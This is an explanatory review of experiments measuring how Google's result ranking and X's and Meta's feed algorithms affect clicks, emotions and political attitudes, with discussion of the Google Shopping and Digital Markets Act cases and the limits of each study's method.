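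### What position and prominence do to clicks

From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 people made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after data cleaning. Google's first link got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it swapped places with the second link.

| Links swapped | Link that moved down | Drop in its click rate | Share of its clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, first and second | First | 19 points | 44% |
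| Google, first and third | First | 27 points | 63% |
| Google, second and third | Second | 6 points | 39% |
| Bing, first and second | First | 26 points | 53% |

The Bing figure comes from only about 600 searches, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise caution. They suspect that the effect is larger on Bing because it puts more adverts and special results on the page, which push the ordinary links further apart.

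The top link got the most clicks in every arrangement, so a link's position affected whether people clicked it. People also responded to how well the link suited their search, since the link Google had ranked first got more clicks at the top than the second or third link did when moved there. Swapping the first two links had a larger effect on searches for which Google reported more matching pages. This may be because the second link is nearly as good as the first when there are many similar pages, but the finding is a correlation and the experiment didn't test that explanation.

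The extension sent a record only when somebody clicked, so the 43% seems to be a share of clicks, not of all searches. If a swap led some people to give up without clicking, the data wouldn't show it. That gap could be large, since about half of the searches without an AI summary in Agarwal and Sen's experiment led to no outside click.

Visual prominence also had a large effect. When a Shopping box was on the page, it took 22.4% of the clicks, most of which would otherwise have gone to ordinary links. Adverts took close to 30% where they appeared. Powermeter could hide parts of a page but never added any, so the team studied the effect of adding a box by treating the page without it as the starting point and the normal page as the change. The next table covers searches that produced a Shopping box.

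| Change to the page | Share of the first link's clicks lost |
|---|---|
| Box added | 23% |
| Box and adverts added | 44% |
| Box added and link moved down one place | 53% |
| Box and adverts added and link moved down one place | 66% |

Each combination reduces the link's clicks more than either change alone, but there is no sign that the changes reinforce each other. If the box and adverts reduce the link's clicks by 44%, and the move removes 44% of what remains, the total loss is 1 − 0.56 × 0.56 = 69%, close to the 66% in the table. These estimates are much less precise than those for the swaps, because only 3.2% of the recorded events involved a Shopping box, which leaves fewer than 2,000 clicks across seven arrangements.

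### From a few browsers to a platform's power

The experiment measured differences between average click rates, whereas performative power depends on the size of each individual change. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues connect the two with a short proof. The average size of the individual changes can't be smaller than the change in the average, as in the shoe shop example, where the figures were 20 and 10 points. A company that can choose any action in F can also produce an effect at least as large as the tested actions did. The largest drop in the experiment, 27 percentage points, is therefore a lower bound on Google's performative power over clicks on its first link for these participants' searches.

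The proof relies on the assumption that altering one search doesn't change what people do in later ones. Someone who finds a poor link at the top in the morning may scroll further down in the afternoon, so the team moved links by only one or two places. An earlier Bing experiment, which featured in the European Commission's case against Google, had to stop after a week because the changes made the results so much worse.

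Even if the assumption held in the experiment, it might not hold for a company that changed its ranking permanently. People click on the top link partly because years of searching have taught them that it's usually a good one. If Google kept demoting the best links, some users would learn to look further down or switch to another search engine, and the effect would shrink. It could also grow, because a website that loses visitors has less money to spend on improving. An experiment that reshuffles the results for each search can't detect either process.

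Assigning each person to one version for the whole study gives their habits some time to adjust, but it requires more people. Agarwal and Sen's two main groups had about nine times as many people as Powermeter had users, but PPC Land reports that they made 68,089 different searches, which is not much higher than Powermeter's number of clicks.

The 85 participants were also a convenience sample, which risks selection bias, and the researchers know only their ages and the languages they search in. Somewhat reassuringly, the Commission reported a similar effect in its 2017 decision when a link moved down two places in the UK.

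The click rates are probably out of date, because the experiment ended before Google introduced its AI summaries. Goodwin (2026), in *Google Position 1 CTR fell 44% in 2026*, reports an industry study in which the top link's click rate fell by 88% on desktop computers, to below the second link's rate, and by 3% on phones. These figures don't come from an experiment, so they can't show what a swap would do now, but they are a good reason to repeat the test before applying Powermeter's percentages to today's page.

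### The Google Shopping case

The team chose its arrangements to resemble the conduct for which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017. Google had favoured its own price-comparison service by showing it in eye-catching boxes and moving rival services down the page, often by several places. The evidence included an analysis of how position and display affect clicks. On appeal, Google argued, among other things, that the Commission's methods were flawed. The EU's General Court dismissed the appeal in 2021, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2024.

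Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show how an investigator could use their estimates in such a case. Google's power over a rival's traffic depends on how much of that traffic comes through Google and on how much of it Google can redirect. They suppose that 80% of a rival's visitors come from Google, close to the maximum of 82% in the Commission's decision, and that 70% of these visitors arrive when the rival is among the top two links. The experiment gives a loss of up to 66% for the first link. They assume that the loss for the second is a fifth smaller, and to be cautious they use the smaller figure for both:

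0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 0.30

On these assumptions, Google could redirect about 30% of the rival's traffic.

The calculation is a useful template, but 30% is not an estimate of what happened to any real company. The 70% is made up. The 66% includes the effect of adverts, while the conduct at issue was the boxes and the demotion of rivals. Replacing it with the 53% for the box and a one-place demotion lowers the answer to about 24%. Google often demoted rivals by more than one place, though, which would raise the answer. Powermeter moved whichever link was first, without recording whether it led to a price-comparison site.

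### The capacity to influence and influence exercised

A platform can have the power to influence its users and not exercise it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey of this field, *Performative Prediction*, note that researchers can use the definition to ask whether a platform could cause a certain change or to measure the effect of something it did.

Powermeter's swaps measure Google's capacity to divert clicks from the first link by demoting it. They don't show whether Google has demoted any site. A search engine that ranked every site fairly could score just as high, or higher, because its users would have good reason to trust the top link.

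Hiding the Shopping box comes closer to measuring Google's own influence, because Google had put the box there. On those searches, the first link got 23% fewer clicks with the box than without it. Agarwal and Sen's estimate for the AI summaries also measures the effect of something Google added. To estimate the effect of the conduct in the Shopping case, researchers would have to run the same searches with and without the update that demoted Google's rivals. They can't do this with an extension, because it can't recover a ranking that only Google has.

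Even when a search engine uses its influence, the effect needn't be harmful, since someone who clicks on the Shopping box may find a better price there. Hardt and colleagues treat power and harm as separate questions and suggest using performative power to flag situations that deserve a closer look.

Carovano worked at the Italian Competition Authority, but the paper doesn't represent the Authority's views. The team leaves open how the measure would fit into existing law. The EU has since moved towards rules that depend less on such measurements. The Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms to rank their own services more favourably than other companies' similar services. In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the European Commission found in July 2026 that Google Search had broken this rule by favouring Google's own services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports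 results and games. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* that the fine also covered restrictions on developers in Google's app store. Because the offence is the favourable ranking itself, the number of clicks it diverts matters less to the verdict than it did in 2017.

The method could matter more in judging whether a remedy works, a use that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also propose. By September 2026 Google had changed its results pages in the EU. *Google says DMA changes in EU resulted in worse degradation of search* (Schwartz, 2026) reports Google's complaint that the changes caused the largest drop in quality in its search engine's history. If outsiders could recreate enough of the old page in an extension and show it to a random half of a group of volunteers, they could measure how many clicks the new page sends to Google's rivals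 and whether it makes it harder for people to find what they want.

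## X: feed experiments without the company's help

Powermeter rearranged Google's results inside volunteers' browsers. Researchers have used the same method to rearrange feeds on X. They also surveyed the users, so they could look for effects on feelings and opinions as well as on clicks. X took no part in this work, and the EU has since fined the company partly for obstructing researchers' access to its data.

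X also gives outsiders two feeds to compare, because users can switch from the default ranked "For You" feed to a "Following" feed, which was chronological in 2023.

### Two feeds for the same person

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected algorithmic and chronological feeds from the same people at the same moment. In February 2023, when X was still called Twitter, 806 American users installed a Chrome extension that copied the first ten tweets in their algorithmic feed and covered the page so that they couldn't read them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets, mixed together in random order.

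This comparison is about as good a counterfactual for exposure as an outsider can get. Both feeds belong to the same person, with the same list of followed accounts, so differences in taste between people can't explain the gap between the feeds.

Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, which would move an average score to about the 68th percentile if scores followed a bell curve. Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. The ranked feed also contained more partisan tweets and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 each), and its tweets made readers feel worse about the other side (0.17).

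For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they wanted the ranked feed's tweets very slightly more than the chronological feed's (by 0.06), but they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranked feed makes people spend more time on the site, so time spent is a poor guide to whether people want the political posts they see.

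Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's tweets by these answers and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranked feed, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side, including attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in Twitter's feed. The re-sorting had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's algorithm, so the result is weak evidence of what a platform could do with all its posts.

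The study shows that ranking changed what Twitter offered people, and that they reacted differently to the two sets of tweets. It does not show an effect on behaviour, because nobody in the study used a different feed. Participants rated how each tweet made them feel just after a survey had asked them to read it. In ordinary use they might have scrolled past it, and any irritation at the other party may fade within hours.

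*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* used the same data to examine which accounts gained from the ranking. Among matched left- and right-leaning participants, the number shown Elon Musk's account rose from 94 in the chronological feed to 179 in the ranked one. Right-leaning accounts in general became more visible, whatever the participant's party. That advantage disappeared after controlling for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to it or retweeted it. The algorithm may therefore have boosted accounts for their style of posting and Musk's attention, without a rule favouring the right as such. The adjustment can't prove this, since Musk's choice of whom to reply to may depend on the account's politics.

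A newer audit suggests that the mismatch between the feed and its users persisted after Twitter became X. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected both feeds from 715 Americans in September and October 2024. A language model labelled the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring for others, and the team compared them with the values participants said they held. Posts from followed accounts tended to match participants' values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the ranking amplified tended slightly to conflict with them (−0.15). The mismatch was clear for Democrats (−0.23) but close to zero for Republicans (−0.04). A repeat of the study found a similar mismatch for Democrats and a very small positive correlation for Republicans.

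Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are to blame. People like and repost posts they agree with, but they reply to posts that annoy them, and X has given replies far more weight than likes. The idea fits how the ranking works, but replies made up only 6.8% of the actions the team recorded, too few to confirm it or rule it out.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

To test whether angry political posts have a lasting effect on readers, researchers have to change how many of those posts people see. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this during the 2024 US presidential campaign and reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

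The participants installed an extension for Chrome or Edge. Whenever they opened the "For You" feed, X sent their browser about 35 posts, which the extension intercepted before they appeared. A small classifier picked out the political posts. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then checked each one for eight attitudes, among them dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence, refusal to cooperate across party lines and willingness to break democratic rules. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. This processing added about three seconds when someone first opened the feed, and the control groups had the same delay.

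The team ran two parallel experiments and randomly assigned people to them. In one, the extension moved each hostile post down the feed by its position times its score times ten, so a post in third place that expressed five of the attitudes would drop 150 places. People could still reach it if they scrolled far enough. In the other, the extension inserted hostile posts near the top. The researchers had no access to X's full stock of posts, so they used ones that X had recommended in the past day to other participants with the same politics.

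Each experiment randomly assigned participants to the altered feed or X's own. Everyone used the normal feed for three days, then their assigned feed for seven. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in the experiment that reduced hostile posts and 529 in the one that increased them. The first treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% compared with the control group, and the second raised it by 23%.

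The main outcome was a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate the other party's supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 points warmer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more hostile posts gave ratings 2.5 points colder than their control group did (0.17 to 4.79).

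Someone who would otherwise have given the other side 30 out of 100 would give it 32 after a week with fewer hostile posts. The change is small, and each experiment's interval only narrowly excludes zero. But the two experiments used different people and moved the ratings in opposite directions by similar amounts, as the team had predicted, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for either result alone.

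Piccardi and colleagues describe the effects as equal to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. This comparison sounds more dramatic than it is, because it implies that ratings have been falling by only about 0.7 points a year, or about two points in three years. The last survey came one day after the treatment ended, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted.

The extension also put short surveys into the feed. While scrolling, people shown fewer hostile posts reported 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and people shown more reported 5 points more. Sadness moved the same way by about 4 points. In the final survey, the groups no longer differed measurably in how often they had felt these emotions over the past week.

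Participants seem unlikely to have skewed the results much by guessing what the researchers wanted and answering accordingly, because 74% said they had noticed no effect on their use of X, and the others guessed at changes that the team hadn't made.

The study found no significant difference between the groups in the engagement measures that interest companies: time on X, daily sessions, likes and reposts. Piccardi and colleagues take this to suggest that a platform could show fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement. The evidence for that is thin. Participants were earning $20 for using X every day, and an email each evening reminded them to look at their feed, so they had little chance to use it less. In the experiment that added hostile posts, people reposted 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group. A gap that large could matter to a company, but the experiment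 was too small to show whether it was real.

This design measures the effect of hostile posts in the feed, but not the effect of X's algorithm, because both treatment groups were compared with people who had X's ordinary ranking. To blame the algorithm, one also has to show that it serves more hostile posts than some alternative would. The ratings that Milli and colleagues collected suggest that it did, at least on Twitter in early 2023.

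### Paying people to change feeds

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking with a simpler method: they paid people to use either the ranked or the chronological feed. YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and each person was randomly assigned to one feed. The experiment ran between July and September 2023 and lasted about seven weeks for each person. Participants got $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed and returning for the final survey, and could earn up to $10 in total.

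The final sample was 4,965 people. Before the experiment, 3,759 of them (76%) had used the ranked feed and 1,206 (24%) the chronological one. The random draw switched some people in each group to the other feed, which created two experiments. One measured the effect of turning the algorithm off for people who had been using it, and the other the effect of turning it on for people who had not.

In the final survey, 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Some also ran a Chrome extension that recorded their actual setting, and 89% of them were on the assigned feed. That figure may overstate compliance in the full sample, since people who agree to install an extension are probably more cooperative than the rest. The extension also recorded their setting only when they ran it.

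Gauthier and colleagues compared everyone assigned to one feed with everyone assigned to the other, whichever feed they actually used. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat comparison. They did this because dropping participants who didn't stick to their assigned feed would have undone the randomisation. Suppose some liberals found the ranked feed too right-wing and went back to the chronological one. Without them, the ranked group would look more conservative even if the feed had changed nobody's mind.

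The price is that it measures the effect of being told to use a feed, which is usually smaller than the effect of using it. In an invented example, 90% of the people assigned to the ranked feed use it, and so do 10% of those assigned to the chronological feed. The assignment has changed the feed of only 80% of people. If their opinions differ by 4 points on average, the effect on the people whose feed it changed is

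4 / (0.9 − 0.1) = 5 points

This correction assumes that the assignment affects opinions only through the feed. Gauthier and colleagues made such a correction using people's own reports of what they did, and say the results were very similar.

The table gives the plain intention-to-treat differences, in percentage points. Each compares people told to switch with people told to stay where they were.

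| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

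All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is. About 25% of the people who switched to the ranked feed called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with just under 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching to the ranked feed also moved the team's combined index of all the policy and current-events questions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

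That is a modest effect, but it came after seven weeks of using a setting that most users have on all the time. It appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample is too small to be confident about the difference. People's party loyalties didn't change.

The extension also saved the first 100 posts in each of a participant's two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17% of the ranked feed and 15% of the chronological one. The share of posts from news organisations differed much more, at 11% of the ranked feed and 27% of the chronological one. Posts from political activists and entertainers made up much of the difference. Any of these changes might have shifted opinions, and the experiment can't separate their effects because people who switched feeds got all of them at once. For example, a reader who sees fewer news reports about the war in Ukraine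 may come to a different view of Zelensky even if they see no more conservative posts than before.

Piccardi and colleagues changed participants' feelings about the other party in one week, while Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on those feelings in seven. The size of the change may explain the difference, since cutting hostile posts by 91% alters a feed far more than switching feeds does, although adding only 23% more hostile posts also had an effect. The participants also differed. To join the 2024 experiment, people had to use X daily during an election campaign and have a feed with at least 5% political posts, a requirement that excluded about a quarter of those screened. Nobody has yet tested both treatments on the same people, so the disagreement is unresolved.

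### Why an effect can outlast the feed

People did not become less conservative when they left the ranked feed, although one might expect them to if the feed makes people more conservative. A small sample can't explain this, because three times as many people took part in the switching-off comparison as in the other, and an effect of the same size would have been easy to see.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, and some users start following those accounts, whose posts then appear in the chronological feed too. Switching the algorithm off removes its ranking, but users still follow the accounts they found through it.

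Following a few more accounts can change a user's feed a lot, because some accounts post so often. Suppose a user follows 100 accounts that each post once a day. The ranked feed then shows them five activists who each post ten times a day, and the user follows all five. When the user returns to the chronological feed, the activists supply 50 of the 150 daily posts, or a third, even though they are less than 5% of the accounts the user follows.

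The team collected lists of followed accounts from 2,387 participants who agreed to share their usernames. People who had switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one were more likely to follow conservative activists than those who had stayed on the chronological feed, but there was no such difference for liberal accounts or news outlets. People who had switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one kept much the same mix of accounts as those who had stayed on the ranked feed.

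The researchers also looked at what participants would have seen in the chronological feed at the end of the study, whichever feed they had been using. The share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for people who had stayed on the chronological one. There was no such gap before the experiment. This is the most direct sign that the algorithm's influence carries over into a feed it doesn't rank, though it rests on the few hundred participants who ran the extension in the final survey.

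The case for lasting effects on opinion is weaker. The team inferred persistence by combining results from two groups, one new to the ranked feed and one that had used it for a long time, rather than by switching the same people on and then off again. The groups had already chosen different feeds before the study. The chronological users were slightly older, more often white and more often college-educated, and they used X more. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but people who deliberately avoid an algorithm may also differ in ways no survey recorded. For instance, they might react more strongly to it because they aren't used to it.

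The asymmetry also surprised the researchers. Co-author Philine Widmer told PsyPost that they had expected some effect on attitudes, but not one so clearly in one direction (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026). The explanation fits the data well, but it needs a test designed for it. Researchers could switch users from the chronological feed to the ranked one for seven weeks, switch them back, and then delete the follows added during those weeks for a random half of them.

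If the explanation is right, it could partly account for why an experiment that moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed in 2020 found no effect on their political attitudes. It also affects Milli and colleagues' comparison, as they acknowledge. Twitter's algorithm had helped shape which accounts users followed, and their chronological feeds came from those accounts. The difference between the two feeds therefore leaves out any influence the algorithm had already had on both.

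### Desktops, payments and a changing algorithm

An extension works only in a desktop browser. When Piccardi and colleagues recruited through the survey firm Bovitz, 4,293 people started the screening, but only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X. Most of the others dropped out because they were on phones or unsupported browsers. The team told participants to use X only on the web for ten days, which was an unfamiliar way to use it for people who were usually on their phones. Those who also used the app saw X's ordinary feed part of the time, which would weaken the measured effect.

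The feed-switching experiment avoids this problem, because anyone can choose a tab on any device. The researchers needed the extension only to record what the feeds contained, but they had to rely on most participants to report which feed they had used.

All participants were paid volunteers, and they leaned left. Democrats made up 66% of the sample in the 2024 experiment. In the feed-switching experiment, 46% were Democrats and 21% Republicans. Random assignment makes the groups within each sample comparable, but it doesn't make the sample representative of X's users. If the ranked feed does mainly persuade Republicans and independents, a sample with more of them would have shown a larger average effect.

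Payment can also change how much people use the platform. Someone who would normally look at X twice a week sees more of the feed if a study pays for daily visits. Gauthier and colleagues let people use X as much as they liked, but they studied only active users and expect smaller effects among people who rarely log in.

X can change its algorithm at any time without telling anyone. If it did so during the seven weeks of the feed-switching experiment, the comparison between groups would still be fair, but the measured effect would be an average across several versions of the algorithm. A bigger problem is that the experiment ended in September 2023. Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024, and X has since rebuilt its ranking system. The finding that switching on the algorithmic feed made people more conservative therefore describes X in the summer of 2023. The effect today could be larger, smaller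 or in the opposite direction.

The measured effect of hostile posts should stay valid for longer, because it depends more on how people react to such posts than on how X ranks them. The browser method will also still work after the algorithm changes, as long as researchers can intercept the feed. They could rerun the experiment every year, with far less design and testing than the first attempt required.

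### Effects that spread between users

In these experiments, as in Twitter's own A/B test, only a small share of users had a different feed, and the people they followed went on posting for an audience that mostly used the ranked one. Let Y(own feed, other people's feeds) stand for one person's outcome. The feed-switching experiment estimates

Y(ranked, others unchanged) − Y(chronological, others unchanged)

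A government that was thinking of banning ranked feeds would want to know

Y(ranked, everyone ranked) − Y(chronological, everyone chronological)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of posts are hostile in the ranked feed and 8% in the chronological feed. An experiment on a few users would find a difference of 2 points. But some of the hostile posts in the chronological feed exist only because the people who wrote them have learned that anger does well in the ranked one. If everyone moved to a chronological feed and those people calmed down, the share might fall to 5%, and the full effect of ranking would be 5 points. The full effect could also be smaller than 2 points, because a chronological feed gives more exposure to people who post constantly, and they may be the angriest.

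Participants can also influence people outside the study. Someone who starts following conservative activists on the ranked feed may repost them to friends who never joined the experiment. If those friends change their minds as a result, the estimate misses that effect of the ranked feed. Spillover between the two groups in the study probably mattered little, because participants were scattered across the country and few would have followed one another.

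Researchers can measure some spillovers by assigning whole communities to a feed instead of individuals, so that most of the people a participant follows have the same feed. Outsiders would struggle to do this on X, because they would need a map of who follows whom and the consent of nearly everyone in each community. Even then, politicians, newspapers and activists with national audiences would keep writing for the feed that most of their readers use.

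## Facebook and Instagram: the 2020 election experiments

The experiments on X relied on browser extensions and payments because the company took no part. In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics change what consenting users saw inside the apps. The changes reached phones as well as desktops, and Meta recorded what each participant saw. Meta employees co-wrote the papers and ran much of the code, so these were not external audits in the strict sense.

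### Who did what

The supplement to *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), one of the project's latest papers, describes how Meta and the academics divided the work. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 colleagues, and Meta could not veto their choices. The academics proposed the questions, which were limited to the 2020 US election. According to *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, from UT Austin's Moody College of Communication, Meta could reject a design only if it was illegal, threatened privacy or wasn't feasible. Academic lead authors had the final say over each paper's analysis plan and text.

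Meta paid for the research, including participants' fees. The academics took no money for this project, though 9 of the 19 who filed declarations had received a research grant from Meta at some point. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys. Meta kept the raw data on individuals, and the academics worked with de-identified data on its secure system. Meta staff wrote the code that turned platform records into usable tables and did most of the initial analysis, while the academics checked the code.

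The team registered its analysis plans in an outside archive before it had the data, which makes it hard to test dozens of outcomes and report only the convenient ones. Meta could ask for changes to a finished paper only to protect private information or meet its legal obligations. For the deceptive-networks paper, Meta asked for clearer wording about how it disables and deletes accounts.

### Three months in date order

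*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) compared the ranked feeds with chronological ones. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a random group of participants on each platform saw the newest posts first. Iyer (2023) recounts in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the researchers predicted chronological feeds would reduce polarisation, but also political knowledge and participation.

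People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and liked and commented less. (Iyer gives the drop as 73%, which looks like a mistake, because 73% is how much more time the control group in a companion experiment spent on Facebook than the average user.) Some of the time went to competitors. Over the whole study, use of TikTok rose by 36% (2.2 hours) and use of YouTube by 20% (5.6 hours).

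The chronological feed also changed what Facebook users saw. Politically like-minded sources supplied 48.1% of its content, compared with 53.7% in the ranked feed, and sources from the opposing side supplied 18.7%, compared with 20.7%. The chronological feed contained over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources but only about half as much uncivil content.

None of this had a statistically significant effect on how far apart people stood on the issues, how they felt about the other party, what they knew about the election or whether they voted. In *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, Stroud and Tucker say they don't know why. The change may not have lasted long enough, or people may get too much of their information elsewhere.

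### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed

Guess and colleagues wrote that their findings "rule out even modest effects", a line quoted in Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023). That claim is fair if the confidence intervals exclude modest effects, because a null result only limits how large the effect can be.

Another experiment from the project, published in 2024, paid 27% of its participants $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. In the Facebook sample of 19,857 people, affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other) was 0.031 standard deviations lower among those who stayed off longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.062.

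Taken alone, that result just passes the usual test of significance. But the researchers tested many outcomes, and about one in 20 outcomes with no real effect will pass by chance. After they corrected for this, the result was no longer significant. "No significant effect" here means that five extra weeks away from Facebook probably lowered polarisation by between 0 and 0.06 standard deviations.

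*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that affective polarisation in the US has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. At that rate, the best estimate equals about a year and a half of growth and the top of the interval about three years, which few people would consider trivial for a five-week period.

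Three feed experiments published in 2023 set a tighter limit on the effect on affective polarisation. One tested a chronological feed, one removed reshared posts, and one showed people less from sources that shared their politics. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, interprets the results as showing effects of less than 0.03 standard deviations.

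Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) describe the last of these experiments in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. Among the 23,377 participants, the control group saw an average of 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while the treatment group saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. The estimated effect was within 0.03 standard deviations of zero on seven of the eight main attitudes. On the eighth, which covered votes and opinions of candidates, it was 0.056, with bounds from 0.001 to 0.111. Nyhan and colleagues say they can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight, but small effects on some of them remain possible.

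Part of the explanation may be that political posts made up only 6.9% of the median Facebook user's feed, so there was little to remove. Broad questions about attitudes may also fail to detect changes. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* mentions an internal Facebook study with a larger sample in which big changes to the algorithm didn't affect well-being either. That study suggested asking people about specific experiences with content instead.

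Still, the experiment that paid people to leave found a small improvement in mood. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *US 2020 Election Study*, an April 2025 working paper found that six weeks off Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was not significant after correction. People's expectations may explain some of the improvement, as with Meta's Project Mercury.

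In the 2026 paper on advertising, Allcott and colleagues removed all political adverts from some participants' feeds for the six weeks before the election. The samples were 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Removing the adverts had no detectable effect on polarisation, turnout or votes, and the intervals excluded changes in polarisation larger than 0.043 standard deviations. This null result is precise, but it is easy to read too much into it. On Facebook, the average control participant saw 23 political adverts a week, and presidential adverts went mostly to people who already supported the party.

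But online adverts are cheap. Allcott and colleagues calculate that their data can't exclude a gain of 30 net votes for every $1,000 spent, five times a published estimate for television. So although the experiment is good evidence that the adverts had little effect on the average voter, it barely helps a campaign manager decide whether to buy them.

### Sixty-three emergency changes

While Guess and colleagues' experiment was running, Meta changed the ranked feed that served as the comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues didn't report these changes in their paper.

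In a separate Meta dataset of link views on Facebook, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sites' share of news views was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 than in the surrounding months. That period included roughly the last seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks. Bagchi and colleagues argue that readers may have wrongly concluded that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

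Their figures allow a rough check. In the experiment, the ranked feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Suppose the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% for the whole three months without touching the chronological feed. If the chronological feed's share is 100, the ranked feed's is 59, and without the emergency changes it would have been

59 / 0.76 ≈ 78

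On these assumptions, the changes explain nearly half the gap, and the ranked feed would still have had about 22% less untrustworthy content. This estimate is rough because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently. A surge in election misinformation could also have hidden part of the changes' effect, but the changes would have had to cut the share of untrustworthy content by 41% to explain the whole gap.

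Polarisation is harder to assess because Bagchi and colleagues had no data on attitudes. If the emergency measures made the ranked feed calmer, people who switched away from it escaped less hostility than they would have in an ordinary month, and the experiment would understate the usual algorithm's effect. The project's own work offers some support for this. A paper published in December 2024, which Iyer also summarises, tracked how posts spread on Facebook and found that views of the largest misinformation cascades fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election. The paper attributes this fall in particular to the emergency measures, which suggests that some of them were in force before 3 November.

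Guess and colleagues had written that their results might have been different "if a different content ranking system were used as an alternative". That caveat is about the feed people were moved to, so it doesn't address the criticism, which is about the feed they left. A co-author, Neil Malhotra, is more direct in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*, saying that the results apply only to the algorithms of autumn 2020.

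Meta took a broader view in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), presenting the findings as evidence on whether its algorithms keep people divided. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, said they added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization". The word "alone" matters because hardly anyone had claimed that these features caused such polarization by themselves.

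*Science* published Bagchi and colleagues' criticism as a letter, with an editorial. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the editors thought the emergency measures might have affected the paper's conclusions and wanted a more prominent caveat than a letter would provide. The later *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, addressed to two of the project's academics, adds the objection that the papers relied on Meta's own classifiers and categories, which makes the studies hard for outsiders to replicate.

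### One feed among 231 million

Even if the ranked feed had stayed unchanged, the experiment would have measured only what happens when a few individuals switch feeds. About 231 million people in the US used Facebook each month in late 2020. About half of Nyhan and colleagues' participants, or 11,700 people, had the altered feed, roughly one user in 20,000. If they were spread evenly, a news page with a million followers had about 50 of them. Its editors had no reason to write calmer headlines for those 50 people, and their friends kept reading, resharing and arguing about what the ordinary feed showed them.

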